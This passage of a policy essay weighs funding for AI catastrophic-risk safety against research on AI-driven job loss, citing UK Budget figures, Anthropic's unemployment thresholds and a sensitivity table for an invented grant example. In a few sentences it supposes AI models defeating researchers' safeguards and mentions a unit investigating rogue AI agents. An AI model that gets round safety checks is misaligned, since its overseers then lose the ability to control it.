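All five principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay concern the most advanced AI models. They are risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the principles include government power to block unsafe models, and that the congressman Greg Casar wants a ban on superintelligence instead. None of the principles is about jobs, although the waiting periods Amodei proposes would probably also delay the automation of office work.

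Britain's autumn 2026 Budget funds both problems. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), by a trade association for technology firms, counts more than £415 million for AI security:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models
- £130 million for two cyber defence projects

The AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and growth, gets £23 million, about an eighteenth as much, though the sums may not all cover the same number of years. The UK government modelled the institute on the AI Security Institute and moved its existing Future of Work Unit into it, according to *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*.

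The Chancellor, John Healey, called national security the first duty of any government, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds that the country will get AI's economic benefits only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand attacks. These are reasons to put security first, but they don't explain why the ratio is 18 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

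The ratio also exaggerates the difference in priority, because a biology laboratory costs more than a team of economists and Britain supports unemployed people through its ordinary budget. Research may be the right thing to fund first, since the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) found that the evidence didn't yet answer many of the most important policy questions. In June the government also announced more than £200 million for AI adoption and skills, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. But much of that money helps firms adopt AI, which could create jobs or remove them.

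### Planning a review

People who divide effort using rough estimates should decide in advance what would change their minds. For each of the three or four most important assumptions, they can work out the value that would reverse the decision and name observations that would change their estimates.

In the earlier invented example, $100 million for safety research was worth $3.4 billion and the same sum for job placement research was worth $2.25 billion. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The second row assumes logarithmic returns.

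| Assumption | Value used | Value that reverses the decision | Observation that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in extinction risk from the safety grant | 1 in a million | 0.66 in a million | Companies ignore the research, or their models defeat the safeguards |
| Yearly philanthropic spending on AI safety | $1.85 billion | $2.8 billion | Funders accept projects they used to reject |
| Chance of the layoffs | 50% | 76% | Job losses spread from young people to experienced workers |
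| Total loss if the layoffs happen | $4.5 trillion | $6.8 trillion | Displaced workers still have no comparable job after two years |

The decision is more fragile than any single row shows, because it also reverses if the safety grant achieves 15% less than expected while the chance of layoffs and the resulting loss are each 15% higher. Safety's lead is only 1.5 to 1, which is a close call by 80,000 Hours' standard. With a lead this small, a funder would do better to support both problems than to move its whole budget each time an estimate changes.

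To detect lasting unemployment, a reviewer could start with the thresholds that Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Economic Policy Framework*:

- At about 5% unemployment, the government would offer wage insurance and training, and give more people investment accounts, which need years to grow.
- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and manage how fast firms displace workers.
- Above historical peaks, it would provide long-term income support, probably paid for by new taxes.

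American unemployment is 4%, still below the first threshold. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market.

The unemployment rate isn't enough by itself to show a lasting change, because an ordinary recession could push it to 10%. High unemployment while the economy keeps growing would be better evidence, especially if workers' share of national income were falling. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force. Youth hiring needs to be tracked separately, because the early signs of harm have appeared there.

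Lasting unemployment should also change which labour projects a funder supports. Job placement research achieves little if there are no jobs, so the money might do more good if spent on designing income support. Anthropic warns that some measures for a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by tying people's income more closely to employment.

Evidence that safety work is failing is harder to interpret, because it can make both the danger look larger and the next grant look less useful. If AI models defeat most of the safeguards researchers design, another grant for similar safeguards will probably achieve little. The funder should then consider other ways to reduce the risk, such as waiting periods or stockpiles of protective equipment, before moving the money to work on jobs. Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents,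 may provide some of this evidence.

If the field were crowded, weaker projects would get money and good researchers would struggle to find useful work. Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down good proposals and sees more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that the field is shorter of staff than of ideas. Total spending is a less reliable sign of crowding. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that giving a cause like AI risk much more than tens of millions of dollars a year would bring strongly diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving now gives more than ten times that and wants to keep growing. But it also expects new philanthropic money, potentially billions of dollars, and wonders whether there will be enough concrete plans to spend it on.

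The best time for a review is when it is easy to change direction. For a funder this may be when a batch of grants ends, and for a person, when a contract or course ends. A funder can also make later changes easier by keeping some expertise in the problem it ranks lower. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on each cause, with one to three colleagues who know enough to give feedback. On the same principle, a foundation that prioritises catastrophic risk could employ one labour economist and expand that work quickly if lasting unemployment appeared.

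### Mistakes in using a ranking

People who rank one problem above another often assume that the lower one doesn't matter. Someone who ranks catastrophe first is probably making this mistake if they oppose wage insurance even when it would take nothing from safety work, or if they can't imagine a labour project better than the weakest safety project they support. A campaigner for workers makes the same mistake by dismissing safety tests for AI models as hype.

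Others copy a division of effort that suits somebody else. A donor might split $1,000 in the same proportions as a billion-dollar funder, or a good economist might retrain as a programmer because AI takeover tops a list. Copying also leads too many people to make the same bet. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord recommends that individuals specialise while the field covers several possibilities.

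People can also easily read any news as support for a decision they have already made. If unemployment stays at 4%, someone who puts catastrophe first may conclude that job loss was a false alarm. If it rises to 10%, they may conclude that AI is more powerful than they thought, and therefore more dangerous. Either conclusion could be right, but if they would draw both, no unemployment figure could change their priorities.

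Using old figures is a simpler error. Coefficient's planned safety spending for 2026 is about six times what it committed in 2024. If the rest of the field has grown as fast and returns are logarithmic, someone who still uses the 2024 budgets will overestimate the value of the next dollar by a factor of about six.
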